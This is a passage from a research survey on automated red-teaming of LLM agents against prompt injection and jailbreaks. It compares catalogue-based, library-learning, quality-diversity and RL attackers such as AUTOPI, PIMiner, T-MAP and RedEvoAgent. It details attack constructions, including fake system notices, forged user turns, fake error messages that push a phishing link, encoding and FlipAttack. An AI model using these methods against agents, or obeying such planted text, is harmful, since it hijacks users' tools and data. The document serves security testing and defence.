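AgentDojo's own attack templates use very little obfuscation, no personas and no dictated replies, so an agent that resists all of them may still be vulnerable to these techniques. This limitation doesn't apply to testers such as VeriGrey, which use AgentDojo's scenarios but write their own attack texts.

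It is harder to say how much the missing classes matter. The agent benchmarks contain no scenario framing, but the competition's attackers hardly used it either. Obfuscation looks like the more serious gap, but attackers may have used it because the email assistant's defences included programs that inspect incoming text for injections, which obfuscation can evade. The percentages also count attempts, so they reflect what people thought worth trying more than what worked.

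Real incidents suggest a different gap, in how attacks are delivered. Damianakis and Psounis analysed 13 disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026. All of them used instruction manipulation, none used more than three classes, and in many the clever part was the delivery. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the data left through an image that the application fetched from an approved address. PIAtlas leaves out such tricks by design, so a tester using it would need another source for them.

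### Do working attacks lie in separate regions?

Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that working attacks form separate regions, one for each way of constructing them. Within a region, an attacker can turn one working text into another by rephrasing it. Texts between regions mostly fail, so a search that makes small changes rarely reaches another region. If they are right, a search that starts from a fake system notice will find plenty of fake notices but probably never an appeal to sympathy. A catalogue would then help by giving the search a starting point in each region.

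They tested part of this on the 4,663 templates that came from benchmarks. They used an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to give each template a position. They then grouped nearby templates without using the PIAtlas labels and measured how well the groups matched those labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.51 when the encoder was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore the topic, and 0.36 without that instruction. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40.

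The encoder evidently captures something of how templates are constructed, but also each benchmark's style. Only 0.2% of template pairs that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks ended up in the same group, compared with 4.8% of random pairs.

The conjecture about search remains untested. The templates include texts that may never have worked, and the experiment didn't test whether small changes could lead from one region to another. Damianakis and Psounis say that testing the conjecture would take a controlled comparison of searches with and without the classes. At least one result suggests that generic search can move between regions. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained on a sequence of targets switched from threats to posing as part of the user's task, which in PIAtlas's terms is a move from social engineering towards instruction manipulation.

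### Keeping the best attack of each kind

A search that keeps whatever works best tends to settle on a few tricks. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example of each kind, even if it is much worse than the best overall. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015), divides the possible solutions into a grid and stores the best one found so far in each cell. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) adapted it to attacks on language models.

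*T-MAP* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools. Its grid, called an archive, crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles. Each of the 64 cells holds one prompt and the trace of what the agent did in response. The prompts come from a malicious user, so this isn't indirect injection, but the search procedure would also work for planted text.

An LLM first writes a prompt for every cell from the risk category, the attack style and the descriptions of the agent's tools. The system then repeats these steps:

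1. Choose a parent cell whose attack got far, and choose a target cell at random.
2. Have an LLM read both traces and work out what made the parent's attack succeed and what stopped the target's.
3. Have another LLM use this diagnosis to write a new prompt for the target cell.
4. Run the agent on the new prompt.
5. Have a judge grade the result: the agent refused, its tool calls failed, it did part of the harm, or it did all of it.
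6. Keep the new prompt if it has a higher grade than the old one. If the grades are equal, the judge compares the two traces.

T-MAP also builds a graph of tool calls. For each pair of consecutive calls, the graph records how often the step succeeded or failed, and why. For example, if an agent keeps failing to post in a Slack channel because it hasn't looked up the channel's identifier, the LLM that writes the prompts can use this record to write one that includes the lookup first.

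The tests of T-MAP used agents running on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including Gmail, Slack and a file system. Each method could generate up to 300 prompts per environment. As a measure of coverage, the table gives the share of cells whose best prompt led the agent to do all of the intended harm.

| Method | Borrows from other cells | Analyses traces | Cells with full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
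| Independent attempts | No | No | 10.0% |
| Iterative refinement | No | Yes | 15.6% |
| Evolution, as in Rainbow Teaming | Yes | No | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | Yes | Yes | 57.8% |

T-MAP averaged 37 of the 64 cells (58%), ranging from 37.5% for a web browser to 84.4% for the file system. It also found an average of 21.8 different harmful sequences of tool calls per environment, compared with 12.8 for the version modelled on Rainbow Teaming.

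Borrowing from other cells made a large difference, perhaps because 300 prompts over 64 cells is fewer than five each, which leaves little room to refine an attack within its own cell. But all four methods had the same grid to fill, so the experiment compares ways of filling a grid and doesn't show that using a grid is better than searching without one. The grid's contents also matter. T-MAP took its attack styles from a 2023 paper on jailbreaking chat models, while AUTOPI searches over PIAtlas's techniques.

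### Writing the catalogue for one agent

The risk categories in a grid like T-MAP's are broad because they have to suit any agent. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates more specific ones from the agent's own list of tools. Given the tools and a broad category such as leaking private information, an LLM proposes six outcomes, such as leaking a password. It then writes five tests for each outcome, one at a time. Each new test has to differ from the earlier ones for that outcome, either in the tools the agent would call or in the malicious content it would encounter.

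Zhou and colleagues tried this on 16 agents, with 30 tests for each of four risk categories per agent, or 1,920 tests in total. Each set of 30 contained 28.4 different tool sequences on average. When the LLM wrote its tests in a single step, without seeing the others, the average was 15.6. Listing the outcomes first raised the average to 18.3, so most of the improvement came from showing the LLM its earlier tests.

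The SIRAJ paper reports an overall gain of about 2-fold in the variety of tool sequences and 2.5-fold in the variety of outcomes. Both figures include tests that the agent passes, so they don't measure coverage of successful attacks. The comparison with Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed set of 429 tests, also depends heavily on the number of tests. The benchmark averaged 5.8 tool sequences, and SIRAJ averaged 6.6 with the same number of tests.

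In a second stage, an LLM rewrites the tests using strategies, such as urgency and authority, that Zhou and colleagues compiled from earlier papers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the target, three independent rewrites succeeded on 34.2% of the tests the agent had first refused. The rate rose to 37.8% when the attacker saw its own failed versions, and to 45.6% when it also saw the trace of the agent's actions. Traces seem to be useful feedback for the attacker, as they were in *T-MAP*.

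### Can a planner chain the techniques?

CALDERA can plan an intrusion because MITRE specified conditions and effects for some ATT&CK techniques. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for a full catalogue of agent techniques, but there are partial attempts. ATAG's rules have conditions and conclusions, but they cover broad risks such as excessive agency rather than the techniques in ATLAS. T-MAP's graph records which tool calls have worked in succession, but doesn't specify conditions for them.

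MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on the personal assistant OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed how the attacks unfold, to find techniques that attackers rely on. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that emulates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbots. MITRE plans to connect this code to CALDERA through plugins. If those plugins work like CALDERA's existing actions, someone will have to write down what each technique requires and what it produces.

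This looks easy for many techniques. For instance, discovering an agent's tool definitions gives the attacker the names of its tools. But exfiltration through a tool also requires the model to obey the planted text, and nobody can look up in advance whether it will. A catalogue of constructions such as PIAtlas could help by giving the planner different wordings to try before it abandons the route.

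## Can a tester build its own store of attack knowledge?

Catalogues such as ATLAS and PIAtlas depend on people to collect and sort attacks. But a tester that runs hundreds of attacks produces a record of what worked, and a language model can read that record and write down the lessons. People can edit the resulting library or give it to a different attacking model, which they can't do with lessons stored in the weights of an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

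### Libraries of jailbreaks

In *AutoDAN-Turbo*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early library of this kind for jailbreaking chat models. An attacker LLM writes prompts for a set of forbidden requests, and a second LLM scores how far the target complied. The program then compares two logged attempts. If one scored higher, another LLM describes the change that seems to have raised the score, and the program stores that description in the library as a strategy with a name, a definition and an example.

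The library indexes each strategy by the target's response to the weaker attempt. When a target later gives a similar response, the program looks up the strategies that brought the largest improvement after such responses. It uses a very successful strategy alone and lets the attacker combine moderately successful ones. If all of them did badly, it instructs the attacker to avoid them and invent a different strategy.

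On HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate averaged 57.7% across eight models. Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies written by people, averaged 33.1%. AutoDAN-Turbo had already been run on the same 400 requests before the test, but its success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets. When Liu and colleagues added seven hand-written strategies from published papers, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%.

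*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes new strategies from research papers instead of from the tester's own attempts. An LLM agent searches for jailbreaking papers from the past year, scores them for novelty and reported results, and writes code for the promising attacks. It also proposes new attacks that combine ideas from several papers. An attack enters the library if it succeeds on at least 30% of a small test set. Otherwise, the agent revises the code. A separate memory records how often each attack and combination of attacks has worked.

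AutoRedTeamer started with four human-designed attacks and added eight. The full library succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 75% for the original four alone and 78% for the eight additions alone. With 240 test requests, these gaps could be partly chance. Zhou and colleagues, who developed AutoRedTeamer, report that building the library took 82 queries, compared with 60,000 for AutoDAN-Turbo. They warn that AutoRedTeamer may find narrow exploits specific to one model or evaluation, and so give a false sense of security.

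### How PIMiner works

Wang and colleagues designed PIMiner for prompt injection, where a strategy has to suit two tasks at once: the one the user asked for and the one the attacker wants. Its strategy files are correspondingly detailed. A file for the office assistant might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Presents the attacker's action as a step that must come before the user's task |
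| Target models | Worked on one model, probably works on a second, failed on a third |
| Tasks | The user asks about follow-ups, the text sits in a calendar entry, and the goal is to send mail |
| Difference from similar strategies | Doesn't pretend to be a message from the user |
| Template | A numbered list of moves, without fixed wording |
| Examples | Complete records of successful attacks, with the surrounding content |
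| Failure conditions | Fails if the assistant checks recipients |
| Notes for the attacker | How to begin, and what to change after each kind of failure |

PIMiner works through one benchmark and one target model at a time. For each scenario, an LLM called the router picks up to three strategies. To keep costs down, it reads only the examples and the sections on target models and tasks in each strategy file. If no strategy fits, the router can choose a blank template, and the attacker starts from scratch.

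The attacker, another LLM, reads the chosen files in full. It may use one strategy, combine several or devise a new one. It then writes an injection and sees the result. If the attempt failed, it has to explain why before writing another. It stops when an attack succeeds or after ten attempts.

PIMiner's attacker uses three levels of memory. The first is the strategy library, which holds knowledge that carries over from one benchmark or target to another. The second is a shorter-term memory that summarises the scenarios already attacked in the current run, including the winning or last failed text for each. The third is the history of attempts on the current scenario, which is the only memory PAIR has. PIMiner attacks five scenarios in parallel, so the later ones benefit from more experience than the first few.

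#### Updating the library

After each training run, an LLM called the digester updates the library. It reads all the successful attacks before classifying any of them, and sorts them by mechanism rather than by wording or setting. It then takes one of three actions for each:

1. If an existing strategy already covers the attack, it adds the attack as an example.
2. If the mechanism is familiar but the setting is new, it also widens the strategy's stated scope.
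3. If no strategy describes the mechanism, it creates a new file.

The digester also examines failures. If a strategy failed on scenarios within the scope stated in its file, the digester narrows that scope. It also records any pattern in the failures as a new failure condition, so even a run with no successes can improve the library. The digester must cite a specific attempt for every change.

Wang and colleagues trained PIMiner on 20 scenarios from AgentDojo and 20 from IPI Arena, against four models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They allowed at most ten attempts per scenario against each model, or 1,600 attacks in total. They then froze the library for testing.

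#### What it learned

PIMiner found seven strategies. The most common, with 50 examples, is to invent a procedure that makes the attacker's action a required first step. This is close to context bridging, the tactic in VeriGrey's prompt. The second most common, with 29 examples, is to fake the end of the tool's output and the start of a new user message. Together, these two strategies account for about 80% of the examples. Two of the other five have only one example each.

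Damianakis and Psounis cite this concentration as a case of a search returning to what has already worked. PIMiner's instructions probably contribute to it, because the router is instructed to prefer an existing strategy whenever one plausibly fits, and the digester to file an attack under an existing one if it can. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a neglected strategy would do if the attacker tried it more often.

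### PIMiner's results

The tests used 21 other scenarios from IPI Arena and 30 from AgentDojo, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the attacker. The table shows how many scenarios the attacker broke within ten attempts.

| Target | In training? | IPI Arena (of 21) | AgentDojo (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 17 (81.0%) | 22 (73%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 16 (76.2%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 13 (61.9%) | 16 (53.3%) |
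| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 9 (42.9%) | 12 (40.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 1 (4.8%) | 1 (3.3%) |

Each of the 21 scenarios in IPI Arena counts for almost five percentage points, so these percentages are much less precise than they look. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 80%, and the single success against Opus 4.5 would be compatible with a rate above 20%. A sample of this size is enough to show that Opus 4.5 is harder to break than Sonnet 4.5, but not whether GPT-5.1 is harder to break than Gemini-2.5-Pro.

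Wang and colleagues also point out that PIMiner's first attempt broke Sonnet 4.5 in 28.6% of the IPI Arena scenarios, while human attackers in the competition averaged 1.0% per attempt. The comparison is uneven because PIMiner had already practised against Sonnet 4.5 on other scenarios from the same competition, and the human average includes attempts people made while still exploring.

#### Comparison with other attackers

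Another test used 30 scenarios from InjecAgent, which PIMiner hadn't trained on.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24% | 32% | 1% |
| TAP | 40% | 54% | 8% |
| Search with a fixed list of strategies | 38% | 65% | 18% |
| RL-Hammer | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PISmith | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PIMiner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PIMiner clearly did far better than the older search methods. It is less clear how much of this is due to the library, because Wang and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the PISmith paper and didn't rerun PAIR or TAP with Opus 4.7 as the attacker. The test also can't separate the top three methods, because all three scored at or near the maximum.

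AgentDojo is harder and shows a somewhat clearer difference between PIMiner and PISmith. PIMiner broke 73% of scenarios against GPT-4o-mini, 63% against GPT-4.1-nano and 53% against GPT-5-nano, while PISmith broke 78%, 81% and 38%. PISmith trains a new attacker for each target. Of these three models, PIMiner had trained only against GPT-5-nano, the one where it beat PISmith. Still, its library of ten files came within five percentage points of a specially trained attacker on GPT-4o-mini, which is a good result against an unfamiliar model.

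#### How much does each memory add?

The ablations are better evidence for the library because they keep the attacking model the same. They used the 21 IPI Arena scenarios and four target models that weren't in training. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker, adding the library and the memory of the current run raised the average success rate by 19.8 points over an attacker that remembered only its attempts on the current scenario. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 17.8 points. Each memory helped by itself, though less than both together, so part of the gain comes from remembering the last few scenarios, which doesn't require a permanent library.

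The router mainly saves money by shortening the attacker's input, by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet. Success fell by 1.2 points with Haiku, or one scenario on one target, and rose by 7.5 points with Sonnet.

Wang and colleagues also added the library to PAIR and ran it with six attacker models from outside the Claude family. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the attacker, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini on IPI Arena rose from 0.14 to 0.52 (from 3 scenarios to 11). Opus 4.7 had written the library, so a cheaper model could evidently use expertise collected by a stronger one. However, GPT-4o-mini was the easiest target in the main IPI Arena test, and the same strategies may help a weak attacker less against a robust target.

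Ablations of other systems support the general idea, though the attacks differ. In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), a jailbreaking system succeeded on 140 of 150 goals with its memory and 108 without it. The full system missed only two of the goals that the version without memory achieved. Choosing memories at random also did much worse than choosing relevant ones. *LoopTrap* (2026), which attacks an agent's decision about when to stop working, lost 7.9 points without its library of learned skills, and the loss grew over 20 attacks. *Evo-Attacker* (2026) combines a memory of attacks with reinforcement learning. It did substantially worse without the memory, though not as badly as it did without the training.

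### RedEvoAgent

PIMiner's library covers how to write an injection. In *RedEvoAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had an attacker learn which existing tools to use. The threat is direct misuse, in which the user gives the agent a harmful request, rather than prompt injection. The attacker has seven tools that disguise or reword the request, and its accumulated knowledge is a single short document in its instructions, called a skill.

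The skill develops in stages:

1. RedEvoAgent tries each tool alone on a set of training cases and ranks the tools by success.
2. The attacker, starting with an empty skill, works through the training cases and may use several tools on each.
3. For each success, RedEvoAgent credits the last tool used before the winning attempt.
4. A stronger LLM reads the records in small batches and makes a limited number of edits to the skill.
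5. The attacker tries the new skill on separate validation cases. RedEvoAgent keeps it only if it does better than the old one, and otherwise records it as a failed revision.

The third step, crediting the last tool, guards against a feedback loop. If the attacker habitually starts with a useless tool, that tool will appear in many successful runs. A skill that counted appearances would then recommend it, and the attacker would use it even more. Crediting the last tool is a crude remedy, since an earlier tool may have made the last one work.

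GPT-4o mini attacked agents that ran on open models inside Claude Code or Codex, two coding products. The table shows some of the results on two benchmarks, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentHarm. ASB's figures are the percentage of test cases in which the attack succeeded, and AgentHarm's are an average score out of 100 for how much of the harmful task the agent completed. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of a request's characters, was the strongest single tool in all four settings.

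| Benchmark and target | No skill | Human-written skill | FlipAttack alone | Evolved skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 77.5 | 78.3 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| ASB, MiniMax-M2.5 in Codex | 80.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 92.8 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code | 15.4 | 13.1 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code | 34.3 | 40.5 | 67.9 | 74.3 |

The evolved skill did best in all four settings and reduced the number of tools used per case. But in the first row, an attacker free to choose among seven tools did worse than one that always used FlipAttack, so the attacker with the skill probably learned mainly to try FlipAttack first. The ablations support this. Removing the initial ranking of tools lowered success in that setting from 93.2% to 76.9%, slightly below the result with no skill, while removing the records of the attacker's runs lowered it by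 only 8.2 points. The second row is better evidence that the attacker learned to combine tools, because there it did much better with the skill than with any single tool.

The comparison with the human-written skill is less informative than it seems, because that skill was generic advice adapted from another system's prompt by people who hadn't seen how the tools performed on these targets. An expert given the same ranking of the tools might well have written a skill as good as the evolved one. The result supports measuring the tools before writing the advice, whoever writes it.

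### A library prepared in advance

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DTap-Red, the attacking agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, a ready-made library of more than 200 strategies. Some are programs that disguise an instruction, and others are advice on what to write and where to put it. For example, a forged conversation in which the user seems to have approved an action works best in an email or chat message, while a malicious link is more convincing in a public review.

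DTap-Red also learns, but it records its successes and failures in a separate memory, organised by type of risk, goal and attacker access. It explores widely at first and relies more on this memory later. According to Wang and colleagues, it doesn't update the library itself for new tasks.

Chen and colleagues used DTap-Red to create attacks against an agent running on a model such as GPT-5.1, selected good ones by hand and replayed them on other agents. In the scenarios with an innocent user and an outside attacker, the replayed attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time against the OpenClaw assistant running on GPT-5.5, and 55.7% of the time against an agent built with Google's development kit and Gemini-3-Pro. Finished attacks can therefore transfer between agents, but we can't tell how much the 200 strategies contributed, because the experiment didn't compare DTap-Red with a version that lacked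 them.

Enlarging the library may also bring diminishing returns. In a 2025 talk, *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Bo Li, one of DTap's developers, reported that success rates rose little after about 15 attack algorithms, because those already covered different routes. PIMiner reached its results with seven strategies. But coverage may keep growing after success rates level off.

### Learned or hand-written?

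Learned libraries look much cheaper, but the savings would be much smaller for a developer who has to build the test environment first. Training PIMiner cost about $20 in queries to the target models. Its attacker, router and digester also used roughly $127 worth of Opus 4.7, which a Claude subscription covered. PIMiner used benchmarks that others had built. DTap took about 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model queries, but most of that presumably went into its simulated environments, its 6,682 tasks and their judges.

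Both kinds of library are readable, so a security team can check a strategy file, delete a bad entry or turn a failure condition into a defence. But the explanations in a learned file are an LLM's account of why an attack worked. PIMiner's digester must cite an example for every claim, but the example shows only that the attack succeeded, not that it succeeded for the stated reason. Testing the explanation would require removing one move at a time from the template and rerunning the attack.

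The evidence that attack knowledge transfers is encouraging, but it covers fairly small changes. PIMiner's library helped against new models and on InjecAgent. RedEvoAgent's skill raised success from 80.8% to 90.5% when MiniMax-M2.5 moved from Claude Code to Codex, close to the 92.8% achieved with a skill developed for Codex. The skill also helped two other attacking models, but all of RedEvoAgent's transfer tests used the same target model and benchmark.

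A learned library can also overfit to the benchmark that produced it. PIMiner wrote separate versions of three of its strategies for AgentDojo and IPI Arena. Separate versions make sense if the two benchmarks call for different attacks, but some of the advice may only suit how each benchmark places its text or judges success. Checking each update doesn't fully prevent this. In one of RedEvoAgent's experiments on AgentHarm, a fourth round of revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so RedEvoAgent accepted the new skill, but the test score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The new version used two tools repeatedly instead of trying a range of them, which happened to suit the 20 validation cases.

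## Does codified knowledge uncover more kinds of weakness?

If developers trained a model to resist the two strategies that dominate PIMiner's library, PIMiner's success rate against that model might collapse, or its other strategies might work nearly as well. Developers can't predict which from the current success rate, because it measures only how often a target fails, not how it fails.

Damianakis and Psounis designed AUTOPI to find as many ways of breaking a target as possible. To score it, they define technique coverage as

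coverage = techniques found in at least one successful attack / techniques in the catalogue

The catalogue is PIAtlas, and they calculate the same ratio for its six classes and for its sub-techniques.

Suppose two attackers each try ten scenarios on the office assistant. Attacker A succeeds in nine, always with a fake system notice. Attacker B succeeds in only four, but uses a different class of attack in each: a fake notice, encoded text, an appeal to urgency, and a request presented as part of a game.

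| | Attack success rate (scenarios) | Class coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 9/10 = 90% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Attacker B | 4/10 = 40% | 4/6 = 67% |

If the developers then train the assistant to ignore fake notices, all nine of A's attacks may stop working, but three of B's will probably still work. Similarly, in ASPIRE, the Exploit expert alone had a higher success rate per test than the Explore expert alone (45.5% against 40.0%) but found far fewer distinct vulnerabilities.

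A technique adds the same amount to coverage whether it succeeds once or a hundred times. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also report how much two successful attacks differ on average. If one attack uses authority and urgency, and another uses authority and a fake notice, they share one technique out of three, so their distance is 2/3. Coverage also depends on the target, because few techniques succeed against a robust model, so attackers can only be compared fairly on coverage if they faced the same model.

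Attackers can exploit simpler measures based on how different the texts look. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), RL-Hammer's developers experimented with rewards for differences in wording or in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Damianakis and Psounis note that attackers can inflate such scores by changing case and adding irrelevant opening words. Neither change would increase technique coverage.

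However, having a catalogue doesn't guarantee variety. *OpenRT* (2026) scored many jailbreaking methods on how varied their prompts were, and the highest score was about 0.8. Rainbow Teaming, which fills a grid of attack styles, scored below 0.001 because it produced almost the same prompt for every request. PAIR, which has no grid, scored 0.787.

### What an incomplete test misses

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose the office assistant withstands fake notices in 90% of scenarios, appeals to urgency in 80% and encoded text in 40%. A test that leaves out encoded text puts the worst case at 80%, when it is really 40%. In general, let *R_c* be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacks of class *c*. If a test includes only some of the classes, *S*, out of the full set *C*, then

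min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

Leaving out classes can therefore make a target's worst-case robustness look higher, but never lower. Even 40% may overstate the target's robustness. If encoded text and fake notices break different scenarios, an attacker who tries both will break more scenarios than either technique does alone.

An unrestricted adaptive attacker may not find the class of attack that a model is most vulnerable to. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By their account, a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of a set of tool-use scenarios with 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, which fakes a new turn in the conversation, it broke the model in 64% of the same scenarios. The general attacker could presumably have tried turn injection too, so it probably used many of its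 attempts on weaker attacks.

This large gap suggests that naming a technique can help even a well-resourced search, but somebody had to name the right one. Damianakis and Psounis don't mention how many other techniques Google tried in this way, and confining the attacker to a poor technique would probably have lowered its success rate.

Google also rewards its red-teaming system for finding fundamentally different manipulation techniques, but not for rewording old ones. This addresses generic search's tendency to narrow more directly than a bonus for unusual wording does. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Google did not publish how it divides strategies into categories or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot compare the system with other attackers.

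### How AUTOPI works

AUTOPI attacks each scenario separately. It gives an attacker LLM the user's request and the attacker's goal, and the LLM writes each injection as one short line. The full version works as follows:

1. Try the benchmark's stock message, if there is one.
2. Write and test one line for each of the 132 entries in the taxonomy file.
3. Write and test three variants of each line that failed.
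4. Stop at the first success, or after 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts.

The file has one more entry than the published list of 131 sub-techniques because one PIAtlas technique has no sub-techniques. Damianakis and Psounis gave that technique its own entry to make sure AUTOPI tries it.

In the second step, which Damianakis and Psounis call the sweep, the attacker sees the definition of one sub-technique and usually an example. The sweep starts with the entries they thought most likely to work, mainly spoofed sources, and leaves most obfuscation until near the end. The attacker also sees the document its line will go into, with a gap marking the place, so that it can match the style.

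In the third step, a judge LLM reads the record of the failed attempt. It picks a reason, such as "ignored as data", from a fixed list and adds a one-sentence factual explanation, but doesn't suggest a remedy. The attacker has to try a different approach within the same sub-technique, and it sees its recent failures so that it doesn't repeat them.

In one AgentDojo scenario, a user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. AUTOPI's seventh attempt, written for the catalogue entry on status and error messages, was a fake error that offered the attacker's action as a fallback. The agent sent the link, so AUTOPI stopped and left most of the catalogue untried there.

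Stopping early saves many runs, but the measured coverage is then probably too low and depends on the order of the sweep. A technique near the end of the list is tried only on scenarios that every earlier technique failed to break. A tester who wants to know which techniques break a particular scenario can let AUTOPI use its whole budget.

Damianakis and Psounis also ran a version without the catalogue. It rewrites AgentDojo's stock message up to 600 times, using the same judge. Apart from the expertise in that message, this is ordinary iterative refinement.

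### Coverage and success on AgentDojo

The main comparison used Qwen3.6-35B as the target and as AUTOPI's attacker and judge. The competitors were PIMiner, the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on a series of targets, and the attacker from AutoDojo. AutoDojo's attacker is an LLM that improves injections by trial and error, with an open-ended menu of strategies and no training beforehand. It doesn't support AgentDojo's difficult office workspace.

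Success rates are compared using equal amounts of computation, because some attempts require much more than others. One attempt takes AUTOPI about 0.6 seconds of processor time, while PIMiner's attacker writes around ten thousand tokens and takes 14.4 seconds. The computation that AUTOPI needed for up to 529 attempts per scenario was therefore enough for only 32 by PIMiner and 41 by the trained attacker. The coverage figures come from a separate test that gave the competitors more attempts, usually 100.

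| Attacker | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios broken, all environments | Scenarios broken, without workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock message, one attempt | 5 | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| AUTOPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
| AUTOPI, refining the stock message | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 86.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
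| AutoDojo | 21 | 38 | not tested | 62.2% |

The catalogue produced the widest coverage, while the trained attacker broke about twice as many scenarios. But these systems differ in much more than the catalogue. PIMiner had built its library on AgentDojo scenarios against this same target. The trained attacker had learned on the AgentDyn benchmark against OpenAI's models, which took an estimated 78 GPU-hours. The whole budget for this test was 51 GPU-hours, so Damianakis and Psounis spread the training time over all the attempts they made with the attacker and counted only a share of it toward the test.

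The two versions of AUTOPI give a cleaner comparison because they share the same models and judge. With 529 attempts each, refining the stock message broke 67.0% of scenarios and used 20 techniques, while the sweep broke 42.9% and used 31. Of the successful rewrites, 99% kept at least one technique from the original message. Refinement had found all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, whereas the sweep had found 24 by then and kept finding more. On this benchmark, going through a catalogue produced more variety but considerably less success. Running both versions broke 70.6% of scenarios with 32 techniques.

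#### How evenly do the attackers use their techniques?

The competitors are less varied than their totals of 21 and 22 techniques suggest, because a few techniques recur in most of their successes. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successful messages claim authority, about as many present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task, and 95% argue that the agent has an obligation. PIMiner's three most common techniques appear in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. No technique appears in more than 72% of the sweep's successes.

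PIMiner and the trained attacker both reach all six PIAtlas classes, but each has only one success that uses scenario framing, such as a persona or a piece of fiction, so a single labelling error could reduce either count to five. The sweep has 16 such successes, covering all four of the class's techniques. The average distance between two successes is 0.75 for the sweep, 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for the trained attacker.

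Testers could also get variety by running several attackers. The three competitors together covered 28 techniques, only three fewer than the sweep. Six techniques, including encoding, switching language and fiction, worked only for AUTOPI, and three worked only for the competitors.

Long messages also make it harder to tell which techniques deserve credit. The trained attacker's successful messages have a median length of 219 words, compared with 31 for the sweep's. A long message may combine a claim of authority, an invented deadline and imitated tool output, and coverage counts all three even if the agent would have obeyed without two of them. The sweep's messages usually contain one or two techniques, so a developer can more easily tell what went wrong. Removing one technique at a time from the long messages would show which ones matter, but the comparison didn't include that test.

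### Is the result circular?

Scoring AUTOPI on the catalogue it searches gives it an advantage over the other attackers, which had no reason to try every entry.

Damianakis and Psounis removed the crudest form of this problem by ignoring which technique each AUTOPI text was intended to use. Three runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text without knowing which attacker had produced it, and a technique counted if at least two runs identified it. In 78% of the scenarios that the sweep broke, at least one successful text contained the intended technique. In the rest, the successful texts contained something else, and AUTOPI received credit only for that.

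The labelling may have slightly disadvantaged the competitors. Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the requests, so the coverage count left out about 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner broke and 5% of those that the trained attacker broke.

#### Equal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. Damianakis and Psounis therefore drew many random samples of 98 successes from each attacker and averaged the number of different techniques per sample. They repeated this with samples of 132 after removing the scenarios where the stock message works on the first attempt, because AUTOPI always succeeds there with the same text.

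| Attacker | Techniques in 98 successes | Techniques in 132 successes, without the scenarios the stock message breaks |
|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep and refinement | 22.9 | 26.0 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 20.8 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 20.5 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 16.5 | 17.1 |

The sweep still leads, so the number of successes doesn't fully explain its coverage, and the trained attacker had more successes than the sweep. But in the first comparison, the sweep's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5, because many of its extra techniques are rare and small samples often miss them.

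#### A measure without the catalogue

The equal-sample check still relies on PIAtlas's classification, so PIMiner would get no extra credit for finding a trick that PIAtlas doesn't distinguish from others. The second check avoids this by measuring the distance between embeddings of the texts, after replacing the attacker's goal in each with a placeholder. It also uses the Vendi score, which estimates the number of effectively different texts in a sample and ranges from 1, when all the texts are identical, to the sample size.

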